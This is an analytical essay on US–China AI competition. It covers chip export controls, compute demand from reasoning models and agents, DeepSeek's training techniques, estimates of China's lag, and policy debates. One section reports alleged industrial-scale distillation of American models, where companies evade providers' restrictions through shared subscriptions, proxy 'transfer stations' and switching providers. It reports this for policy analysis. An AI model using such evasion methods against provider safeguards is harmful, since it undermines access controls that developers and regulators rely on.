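Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, described such a handicap in January 2026. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, he said that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones and were putting huge amounts of it into next-generation research. He said Chinese companies used most of their compute to meet customers' daily demand. If his account is typical, China's millions of chips help its researchers less than the total suggests.

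## Do reasoning models, agents and wide use need fewer chips or more?

Each answer from an AI model takes less computing power as methods improve, but total demand keeps growing because people use models more often and for longer tasks. Small, cheap models are enough for many everyday uses, so a chip shortage does little to prevent those uses. It does more to limit reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and agents, which carry out many-step tasks with little supervision.

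### The case for small models

Chatham House argues that the AI race now depends on who puts models to use and benefits from the higher productivity, as well as on who builds the best model first. Small models become more valuable as companies adopt them for particular jobs, even if their developers never had the best chips. A country could therefore get much of the economic benefit of AI without carrying out the largest training run.

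The argument is most convincing for routine work. The ability to prove theorems adds little to a model that already sorts customer complaints correctly. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, says cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). If prices roughly reflect computing power, choosing a smaller model can reduce the computing power needed by a factor far larger than the sixfold gap between the chips in the United States and those available to China.

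A June essay in Fortune (2026) describes wide use of AI as China's real aim. Chinese companies have less capital, less computing power and smaller profits at home, so they concentrate on open models, low costs and new applications. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that open models let Chinese companies deploy AI cheaply in factories, logistics and robotics, where China is already strong.

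Chinese models are also popular with some users abroad. In mid-July 2026 they held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose between many models, according to Fortune (2026). Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the American start-up Cursor built a coding model on Moonshot AI's Kimi. But OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that only 5.8% of American businesses that pay for AI used any platform of this kind in June, and it describes adoption of Chinese models as still very low.

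Foreign users of Chinese models also don't necessarily use China's chips. On one day in September, outside companies handled about 75% of OpenRouter's traffic to Zhipu AI's open-weight model GLM-5 and about 70% of its traffic to DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate*. The popularity of these models is good evidence that Chinese developers can train them, but weak evidence that China has enough chips to run them for everyone who wants them.

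### Cheaper answers, and many more of them

Companies measure use in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Daily use in China rose 1,400-fold, from 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion by spring 2026, according to figures from the country's National Data Administration reported by Fortune China (2026).

Efficiency didn't improve nearly as fast. If the cost of running a model of a given ability fell five- to tenfold a year, the rate found for science and mathematics tests, it fell 25- to 100-fold over the two years. The total cost would still have risen 14- to 56-fold, and by more if users moved to better models. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises demand so much that total consumption of it rises.

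### Spending compute on each problem

An ordinary language model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps. These steps may run to thousands of tokens, and the model can use them to check its work or abandon a bad approach. A developer can use still more compute by having the model try the same problem several times and choosing the best or most common answer. Extra compute can therefore improve an answer long after training has ended.

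Developers teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, usually on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with tests. The model writes many answers to each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. If a model writes 16 answers of 10,000 tokens each, it generates 160,000 tokens to learn from one problem. Hard problems take more answers, because training needs at least one success to learn from.

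Much of this training consists of running the model, which makes it easier to spread across separate groups of chips. These groups can generate trial answers and send the text to a central cluster, which adjusts the weights and sends back an updated model. A developer could use Huawei chips or several small rented sites to generate the trial answers. This makes one enormous cluster less essential, but it doesn't reduce the total computing power needed.

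An agent multiplies the computation again. To fix a software bug, it might read dozens of files, write a change, run the tests, read the error messages and start over. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents have used 100,000 to 2 million tokens to produce a fix of 10 to 50 lines.

### A short answer and a long task

Running a model takes about two operations for each weight it uses, one multiplication and one addition, for every token:

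operations ≈ 2 × weights used × tokens

Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token and runs at 10% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed, or about 10^14 operations per second. A short question and answer might take 500 tokens.

| Task | Tokens | Operations | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 10^14 | 1 second |
| Bug fix, low end | 100,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 3 minutes |
| Bug fix, high end | 2 million | 4 × 10^17 | 67 minutes |

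The bug fix takes 200 to 4,000 times as much compute as the short answer. A foreign data centre can rent about 760 H100s to Chinese companies without a new licence. Those chips could produce 65 million short answers a day, or 16,000 to 330,000 bug fixes. The true difference may be smaller, because token counts for agents often include the same text many times, and a chip can reuse its earlier calculations for that text.

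At the same settings, China's 140 trillion daily tokens would need more than 3 million H100s, more than all the computing power Chinese developers had at the end of 2025. Chinese services must therefore be using much smaller models than the one in the example, or running their models much more efficiently. This supports Chatham House's point about small models, but also suggests that Chinese companies would need many more chips to give all their users a large model.

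Saving earlier calculations takes memory, and longer tasks need more of it, so a chip can run fewer agents than short chats at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* summarises an estimate, based mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Memory is also the part that China finds hardest to make, so counting Huawei's processors understates how much a memory shortage affects agents.

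The world's capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Even so, the largest American developers are short of chips.

### What Anthropic pays for chips

Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). That was 58% of its revenue and nearly five times what it spent a year earlier. Revenue grew faster, about 12-fold, to $17 billion.

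About $5 billion of the spending went on compute Anthropic bought under short-term contracts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company said this compute costs significantly more than compute from long-term deals, and blamed it for most of a $567 million operating loss. Anthropic could have avoided some of that cost by serving fewer customers or doing less research. Its willingness to pay extra suggests it expected the additional chips to be worth more than they cost.

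Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, as growing use more than offset the roughly $600 million lost to price cuts and discounts. The company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. These commitments are weaker evidence than its current spending because they depend on a demand forecast that could be wrong. The accounts don't show how much of the quarter's compute went to customers and how much to training and research.

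### Does a chip shortage explain China's lower revenue?

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that six leading Chinese AI companies have about $11 billion a year in AI revenue, about 10% of the roughly $105 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic have together. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%* (张) lists about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba and $1.8 billion for Zhipu AI.

EconoTimes says the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba also cover cloud computing and related businesses, while 张 says they mainly cover access to models. 张's account is more plausible, because Alibaba's AI cloud and computing services brought in $7.1 billion in a single quarter. A broader definition of AI revenue would make the gap look smaller.

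Low prices are one reason for the gap. About 6% of MiniMax's app users paid in the first nine months of 2025, similar to the roughly 5% of ChatGPT users who paid that year. But MiniMax's standard video subscription starts at 55 yuan (about $8) a month, and Zhipu charges about $12 for its chatbot, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20.

Open weights keep prices down further. Zhipu released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026 at half price, and a day later 12 other companies were offering it. Within 20 days, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models, according to 张. The rest goes to companies that run the models on their own chips.

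A comparison of computing power also suggests that chips aren't the main direct cause of the revenue gap. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had slightly more, and Anthropic was well behind. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had less than twice the 2.8 million available to all Chinese developers. The six Chinese companies had only part of that total, and ByteDance also needs chips to recommend videos. But even if the six had just half of it, chips would account for at most a fourfold difference in revenue, leaving a factor of 2.5 to explain. The calculation is rough because American companies added a lot of computing power between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the date of the revenue figures.

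Chips could matter in less direct ways. Companies with less compute for training may build weaker models that they have to sell cheaply. A chip shortage also makes open weights more attractive, because a company that can't serve foreign customers itself can still win users by letting others run its model. DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute for training, which would be difficult if it had to serve everyone who uses its models.

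Some companies wanted more chips than they could get. Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 because it had trouble obtaining AI chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Alibaba, which can produce its own chips and has better access to overseas data centres, did not have this problem.

Chinese AI companies are limited by money as well as chips. Rhodium Group expects them to spend $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, while American data-centre investment will be about $800 billion. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 16 billion yuan more than they took in during the first half of the year. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the report, said that in the long run financing constraints "will be probably more decisive", according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). A company with too few chips earns less and then has less to spend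 on chips, but Chinese companies would still have to raise the money if the export controls ended.

### When chips do the research

Until recently, a laboratory needed people to design experiments and chips to run them. As agents take over more of the programming and analysis, laboratories can also use chips for some of the work that people did. A company with more chips can run more agents, or run the same number faster.

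AI agents that can do research change the dispute over whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. If researchers can, a company with plenty of chips can create more research labour by running agents. If they can't, progress depends on experiments, which also need chips. A country short of chips is at a disadvantage either way, although a large pool of human researchers would help in the first case.

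AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. A rival with a seventh of the computing power and an equally efficient model would need 42% of its chips to do the same. The remaining 58%, which it could use for experiments, training and customers, would be less than a tenth of what the leader had left.

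The evidence so far shows that researchers use agents heavily, but not how much agents speed up their work. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. That pace can't last long, since a year of it would mean a 4,096-fold increase, and the figure measures what the researchers use rather than what they discover. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capability index. But agents can be useful without replacing a whole employee, and AI development includes a lot of programming that tests can check automatically.

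### Which uses a shortage limits most

A chip shortage affects short answers and small specialised models least. Factories can inspect parts and banks can sort documents with models that need few chips, as do small military models. China's use of tokens grew 1,400-fold under export controls.

The argument about wide use is harder to make for agents. If Chinese developers had 14% of the world's capacity at the end of 2027, the same as their share of computing power two years earlier, they could run about 5 million to 24 million agents at once on frontier models. That would be plenty for the government's priorities but too few for a workforce of more than 700 million. Efficient open models could raise the number to hundreds of millions, but much depends on whether they can do long tasks reliably. A small model that fails halfway and has to start again may save little compute.

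A chip shortage probably limits reinforcement learning and automated research most, because a developer can nearly always use more trial answers, more agents and more experiments. Chinese companies can leave much of the work of serving foreign users to outside hosts, as DeepSeek does. But handing over research on unreleased models would risk revealing their methods, so they have to do it on chips they own or rent.

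## What do China's leading models show about the constraint?

Since 2023, Chinese developers have usually trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months, often while using far less computing power per model. That record shows that chip controls could not keep advanced AI out of China altogether. It is harder to tell whether the controls have delayed Chinese models, because leading Chinese companies used American chips to train them and, according to US agencies, used the answers of American models as training data.

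### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek, an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training used 2,048 H800s and took 2.788 million chip-hours, almost all of them for pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens. The H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's well-known training cost estimate of $5.576 million assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

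That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledges. If the final run made up 12 to 23% of DeepSeek's spending on research compute, as at Z.ai and MiniMax, the total would be $24 million to $46 million. Buying the cluster would also cost more than $5.576 million. Its 2,048 chips would come to about $70 million at the average price of $34,000 each that Megaspeed later paid. Both totals are still small compared with the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

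V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It therefore needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a model the same size that uses all its weights for every token, although such a model would probably perform better. A routing component scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the eight highest-scoring ones. If too many tokens go to the same experts, the chips holding those experts fall behind while others sit idle. To prevent this, the software slightly lowers the routing scores of overloaded experts after each training step and raises those of underused ones.

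DeepSeek did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so one unusually large number can cause large rounding errors in all the others. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that an outlier affected only its own group. In trial runs on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

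The experts are spread over many servers, so the chips have to keep sending tokens to each other. Without countermeasures, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. A scheduling method called DualPipe lets each chip calculate for one batch of text while it exchanges data for another. DeepSeek also sent each token to at most four servers, because the links between servers were less than a third as fast as the links inside them. Slow communication was the H800's main handicap, so these measures were DeepSeek's most direct response to the controls.

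A fourth technique, multi-head latent attention, saves memory when the model runs. V3 stores its earlier calculations in compressed form and reconstructs what it needs.

V3 still followed the scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict that a model like V3 would take about 2.5 million chip-hours to train, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's achievement was to combine several methods well and get ordinary efficiency from weakened chips.

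### Why R1 divided opinion

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 that it had trained further to reason before answering. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations in total, only a fifth more than V3. R1 scored 139 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, scored 134, and OpenAI's o3-mini, released 11 days after R1, scored 141. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day.

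Many people concluded that the export controls had failed, because DeepSeek, a little-known company, had nearly matched OpenAI's latest small reasoning model using chips that Washington had meant to be second-rate. The chip shortage might even have helped by forcing DeepSeek's engineers to be more careful.

Defenders of the controls pointed out that the H800s had been legal when Nvidia sold them, so DeepSeek's success showed that the 2022 rule was badly designed, which BIS had already recognised by restricting the H800 in 2023. High-Flyer had also reportedly bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. A sales ban doesn't take away chips a company already has, so its effects appear only as those chips become outdated. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was.

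R1 was a poor test of the stricter rules, as their defenders say, but those rules could not have prevented a training run as small as V3's. At the end of 2025, Chinese developers had access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, more than 1,300 times the computing power of DeepSeek's cluster. To prevent runs as small as V3's, a government would have to stop almost all chip sales, smuggling and domestic production.

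### DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3

The training runs behind most leading Chinese models grew slowly after DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 a year later, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 in January 2026. Training compute therefore less than doubled across these models in 13 months, while the compute used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year. A shortage of chips would explain this, but so would a decision to use more compute for experiments and reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may be an exception, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

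Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. If Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5 is right, Moonshot used about an eleventh as much training compute as OpenAI. This is an example of the access effect.

DeepSeek built a much larger model in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a main version, V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, of which it uses 49 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The usual formula puts the pre-training at

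6 × 49 × 10^9 × 33 × 10^12 ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

or about three times as much as V3. The largest training runs in the world have probably passed ten times that amount.

V4's design also needs less of the hardware that China finds hardest to make. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the memory for storing earlier calculations. It does this by merging the stored numbers for neighbouring tokens and, in some layers, using only the entries most likely to matter. DeepSeek tested V4's method of overlapping communication with calculation on Nvidia and Huawei chips. On both, ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as in a version without it.

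Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in K3's development. If so, restrictions on importing chips did little to stop Moonshot from using them, and K3 isn't evidence of what the company could have built with the chips available inside China.

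### How far behind are Chinese models?

A lag in months can measure either how long a follower takes to match a particular leading model or how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 became the first Chinese model to beat the score of OpenAI's o3 in January 2026. o3 was released in April 2025, so by the first measure China was nine months behind. But the first American model to beat K2.5's score was GPT-5, in August 2025, so by the second measure China was less than six months behind.

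Most published estimates measure the gap backward from the best Chinese model. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI took that model and found the last date when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Through the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in early 2024, when Chinese developers were still trying to match GPT-4. They succeeded that May, 14 months after its release.

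Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind closed ones on average. This comparison is useful for judging China's lag because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights and the American frontier is closed. But the estimate favors open models, since Epoch AI counts one as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months. So the fall from seven months to four doesn't by itself show that China gained three months on the United States.

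The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, compared two indexes for Kimi K3 and got very different answers:

| Comparison | Backward-looking lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 on reasoning | 3 to 6 months |
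| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Artificial Analysis, a testing company, gives 58% of the weight in its index to agents and short coding tasks, where K3 is strong. Epoch AI's index covers a wider range of skills, and Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the results. K3 had no official score on that index at the time, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the available results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

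Developers' own comparisons are even less reliable. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested long documents, cybersecurity or biology. Epoch AI finds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers train more aggressively for the public ones.

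Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University puts it at 2.7% on a leaderboard where users compare two answers and vote for the better one. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper, gives about 3% and calls it the lowest on record. On a leaderboard of this kind, only the difference between two scores has a clear meaning. If the top score is 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, and the usual formula gives the leader a winning chance of

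1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%

Users would therefore prefer the better American model in 56% of the votes that pick a winner. This is a real but small advantage in everyday conversation, where most leading models are already good enough. It is weak evidence of how the models compare on hard research problems.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found a clearer American lead. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and the gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the export controls, so it isn't neutral. But its result fits the other measures, which show Chinese models closest on popular tasks and furthest behind on difficult ones.

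### The American models of November 2026

In July, K3 was about five points behind Claude Fable 5, then the leading public American model, on Epoch AI's index. It is now more than 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. Fable 5.2 scored 174, roughly tied with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

scaling01 had argued in July that Chinese models seemed to have caught up partly because American companies were holding back their best models. The November scores support this explanation. Moonshot's scores had been rising by about 14 points a year, so at that rate it would take until November 2027 to match Fable 5.2. That would be a lag of about a year, compared with the five months that scaling01 calculated for K3 by looking backward.

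If K3 was still the best Chinese model on November 9, the backward-looking lag had grown to nine months, but only because K3 was four months older. New American releases don't affect this measure, which is a serious weakness when the best models improve suddenly. The calculation is rough because K3's score was preliminary and Epoch AI revises the scale as it adds results. Z.ai has since released GLM-5.4.

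### Learning from American answers

In distillation, one model, the student, learns from a stronger one, the teacher. A developer with full access to the teacher can train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. DeepSeek did this with its own models when it trained specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding and combined them into V4. An outsider usually gets only the text of the teacher's answers, but it can still collect millions of good ones for the student to imitate, or have the teacher grade the student's work.

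American agencies say that Chinese companies have distilled American models on a huge scale. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory from September, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that DeepSeek used some of those tokens to train V3 and R1. The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and sent requests through middlemen known as "transfer stations" to avoid geographic restrictions.

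The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, but the quantities suggest a more limited role. Ten billion tokens would be about 0.03% of the text DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro, so a developer still needs chips for pre-training. That much text could still be valuable in post-training, where a fairly small number of excellent answers can greatly improve a model. Post-training took only 5,000 of V3's 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek has confirmed that it distilled reasoning ability into V3 at that stage, though from a model in its own R1 series.

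scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the pace of progress. Since about August to October 2025, Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could training for popular benchmarks or the ordinary advantages of following someone else.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that wider use of distillation could undercut the chip controls. A developer that trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs gets some of the benefit of the computing power used to train the teacher, without needing access to the teacher's chips. Export controls on hardware don't cover this, so most of the response has come from the American companies.

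### What the countermeasures have done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder since the agencies' warning. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. A person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards. Z.ai still hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new limits on renting chips could push the release into 2027.

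Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot began distilling Google and Meta models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that developers can also buy other people's conversations with a model. This is harder to prevent, because an American company can block a suspicious account but has much less control over what its ordinary customers sell.

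Access to models for distillation is a weaker chokepoint than access to chips. Several companies offer strong models, and if some block a developer, it can still train on answers from any that don't. Copying those answers also costs almost nothing. But a developer that lost access to the newest models would have to keep learning from older ones, which become less useful as the frontier advances.

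The chip restrictions could have a larger effect on Moonshot. The company expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, which would put the release of Kimi K4 in mid-2027. If each new model is five months behind the frontier at release, a company that releases one every six months is eight months behind on average, because its latest model is, on average, three months old. Releasing one every 12 months instead would raise the average lag to 11 months. Releases by other Chinese companies would reduce the effect on the national gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

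These forecasts come mainly from anonymous people close to the companies, who may prefer to blame Washington for delays that would have happened anyway. Moonshot's forecast also assumes a complete loss of foreign compute, which the rule doesn't require.

### What would the gap be without the controls?

The gap between the leading American and Chinese models narrowed from 14 months in early 2024 to a few months in early 2026, while the United States was mostly tightening its controls. Chinese companies were using stockpiled, smuggled and rented American chips throughout, and the spread of reasoning models and distillation made catching up easier, so the narrowing doesn't show that the controls had no effect. Without them, the gap might have narrowed further or closed.

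The controls explain only part of the gap. American investment in data centres in 2026 is nearly six times what Chinese companies are expected to spend on AI infrastructure, a ratio close to the gap in computing power. Chinese companies would probably have fewer chips than American ones even in a free market, though some spend less now because they can't get the chips they want. If they could have had twice as much computing power without the controls, the lag formula given earlier implies that they would be about six months behind, compared with nine months for a sevenfold gap. On that assumption, the controls account for about a third of the lag.

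Differences in talent and management can matter more than chips. European developers face no comparable American restrictions, yet Mistral Medium 3, a French model from May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, four points below DeepSeek's R1 from four months earlier. scaling01 found in July that even Google, which has enormous computing power, was behind the leading Chinese companies on Artificial Analysis's index. Both comparisons show that having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a leading model, though neither shows that chips are unimportant. A country with unusually capable developers can also be only slightly behind the leading models even while a chip shortage holds it back.

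China's progress also depends partly on America's. A LessWrong post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separates what China develops with its own compute, talent and data from what it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the help that American models give Chinese researchers. If the American contribution is large, a lag of a few months doesn't mean that China would reach the same capabilities a few months later on its own. Chinese developers would also slow down if American companies stopped releasing better models.

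### A test in 2027

The November rule could provide better evidence, because it may reduce Chinese companies' access to computing power quickly and unevenly. But it coincided with the crackdown on distillation, so a slower year for Chinese models could be the result of either. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays at Z.ai and DeepSeek to both.

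Timing should help to separate them. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get licences, so a shortage of rented chips should mostly affect models that come out later. The rule had barely taken effect when GLM-5.5 missed its November date, so a chip shortage is an unlikely cause of that first delay. If GLM-5.5 comes out early in 2027 and later models arrive on schedule, the rule will have had little effect on training.

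Differences between companies will be more informative. Moonshot has less computing power in China to fall back on than Alibaba, so if Moonshot falls much further behind and Alibaba doesn't, a shortage of compute is the likely reason. If all the companies accused of distillation slow down by similar amounts, the loss of answers from American models is a better explanation. Researchers would have to compare the models on private tests, since a company short of both chips and good answers to train on has even more reason to train for the public tests.

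## What should national security planning assume about chips?

How tightly the United States should control chips depends on how much a lead in computing power matters. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations and the AI company Anthropic think it may soon matter a great deal, so they want stricter controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell China older chips so that it keeps relying on American technology. Chatham House would keep the chip controls but add others, because it expects China to get around any single control.

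### Tightening the controls

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest case for stricter controls. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories have talented researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few chips. They have stayed close to American laboratories by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped these practices.

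Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply the value of compute rather than replace it. A company with more chips can run more experiments, find more improvements, and apply each one across more chips. Anthropic expects this feedback loop to strengthen as AI models do more of the research. It also cites Chinese executives who say export controls are holding them back. One executive at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

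Anthropic's second reason for wanting a large lead is that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. A large lead would leave time for safety work and strengthen the US position in talks with China.

McGuire thinks the Megaspeed case shows the risk of leaving private companies to enforce export controls, and he wants Congress to write some of the limits into law so that no administration can quietly relax them. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, also expects compute to be decisive. He estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and says the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

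Anthropic would gain from the policy it recommends, since it competes with Chinese developers for customers and with other buyers for chips, but its position has been consistent. Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on its behalf that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

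Huang told Congress in December that China should be able to buy earlier generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Rhodium Group describes this camp as arguing that tighter controls would only speed up China's self-reliance, and that AI that helps build AI is another normal step in development.

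The argument depends on software as well as chips. Every program that Chinese engineers write in Nvidia's CUDA makes switching to Huawei more expensive, and Huawei's software improves more slowly because it has fewer users. Meanwhile, the US government can threaten to withhold the next generation of chips.

In September, Huang also rejected calls to slow AI development, two days before the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slowdown (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Nvidia would profit from selling to China, so Huang's interest is as obvious as Anthropic's.

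David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, defended Huang when Huang briefly lost his job over the Megaspeed scandal in November. Rhodium Group reports that Sacks presented the removal as a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies and suggested that Huang's support for open-source AI was part of the motive. This claim about his opponents' motives has no bearing on whether selling chips would keep China dependent.

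### Chips as one layer of control

Chatham House proposes combining three kinds of restriction. Governments would set compute thresholds for training powerful models, control what users may ask those models to do and on what scale, and verify who uses frontier systems through the cloud. A developer might get round one of these, but evading all three would be much harder and more expensive.

Parts of this system already exist. The November 2026 rule covers renting chips abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic have put limits on distillation, though Moonshot reportedly got around those limits by switching to other American models.

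None of the extra layers applies to a Chinese model running on Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre, and a company that downloads an open-weight model can run it without anyone's permission. The layers therefore work best while China is short of chips, which is a reason to keep the hardware controls strong.

Anthropic also wants limits on access to models, so it and Chatham House agree more than their language suggests. They disagree more about the role of allies. Chatham House thinks Washington is too unpredictable for other countries to rely on American infrastructure, and advises them to spread their systems among like-minded states. This would protect them from sudden changes in American policy but give Washington less control over who uses the chips.

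### Would a lead in AI last?

The case for urgency rests mainly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. Developers already use models to write code and improve how chips run. In its full form, models would build their successors without human help. Rhodium Group says this is not yet possible but may be near. It says the fundamental question is whether this would give the leader a decisive advantage.

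According to CSIS, some planners believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will start a "hundred-year dynasty". Anthropic predicted in an earlier policy statement that the first nation with powerful AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". Its 2026 paper is more cautious and describes a contest with no finish line.

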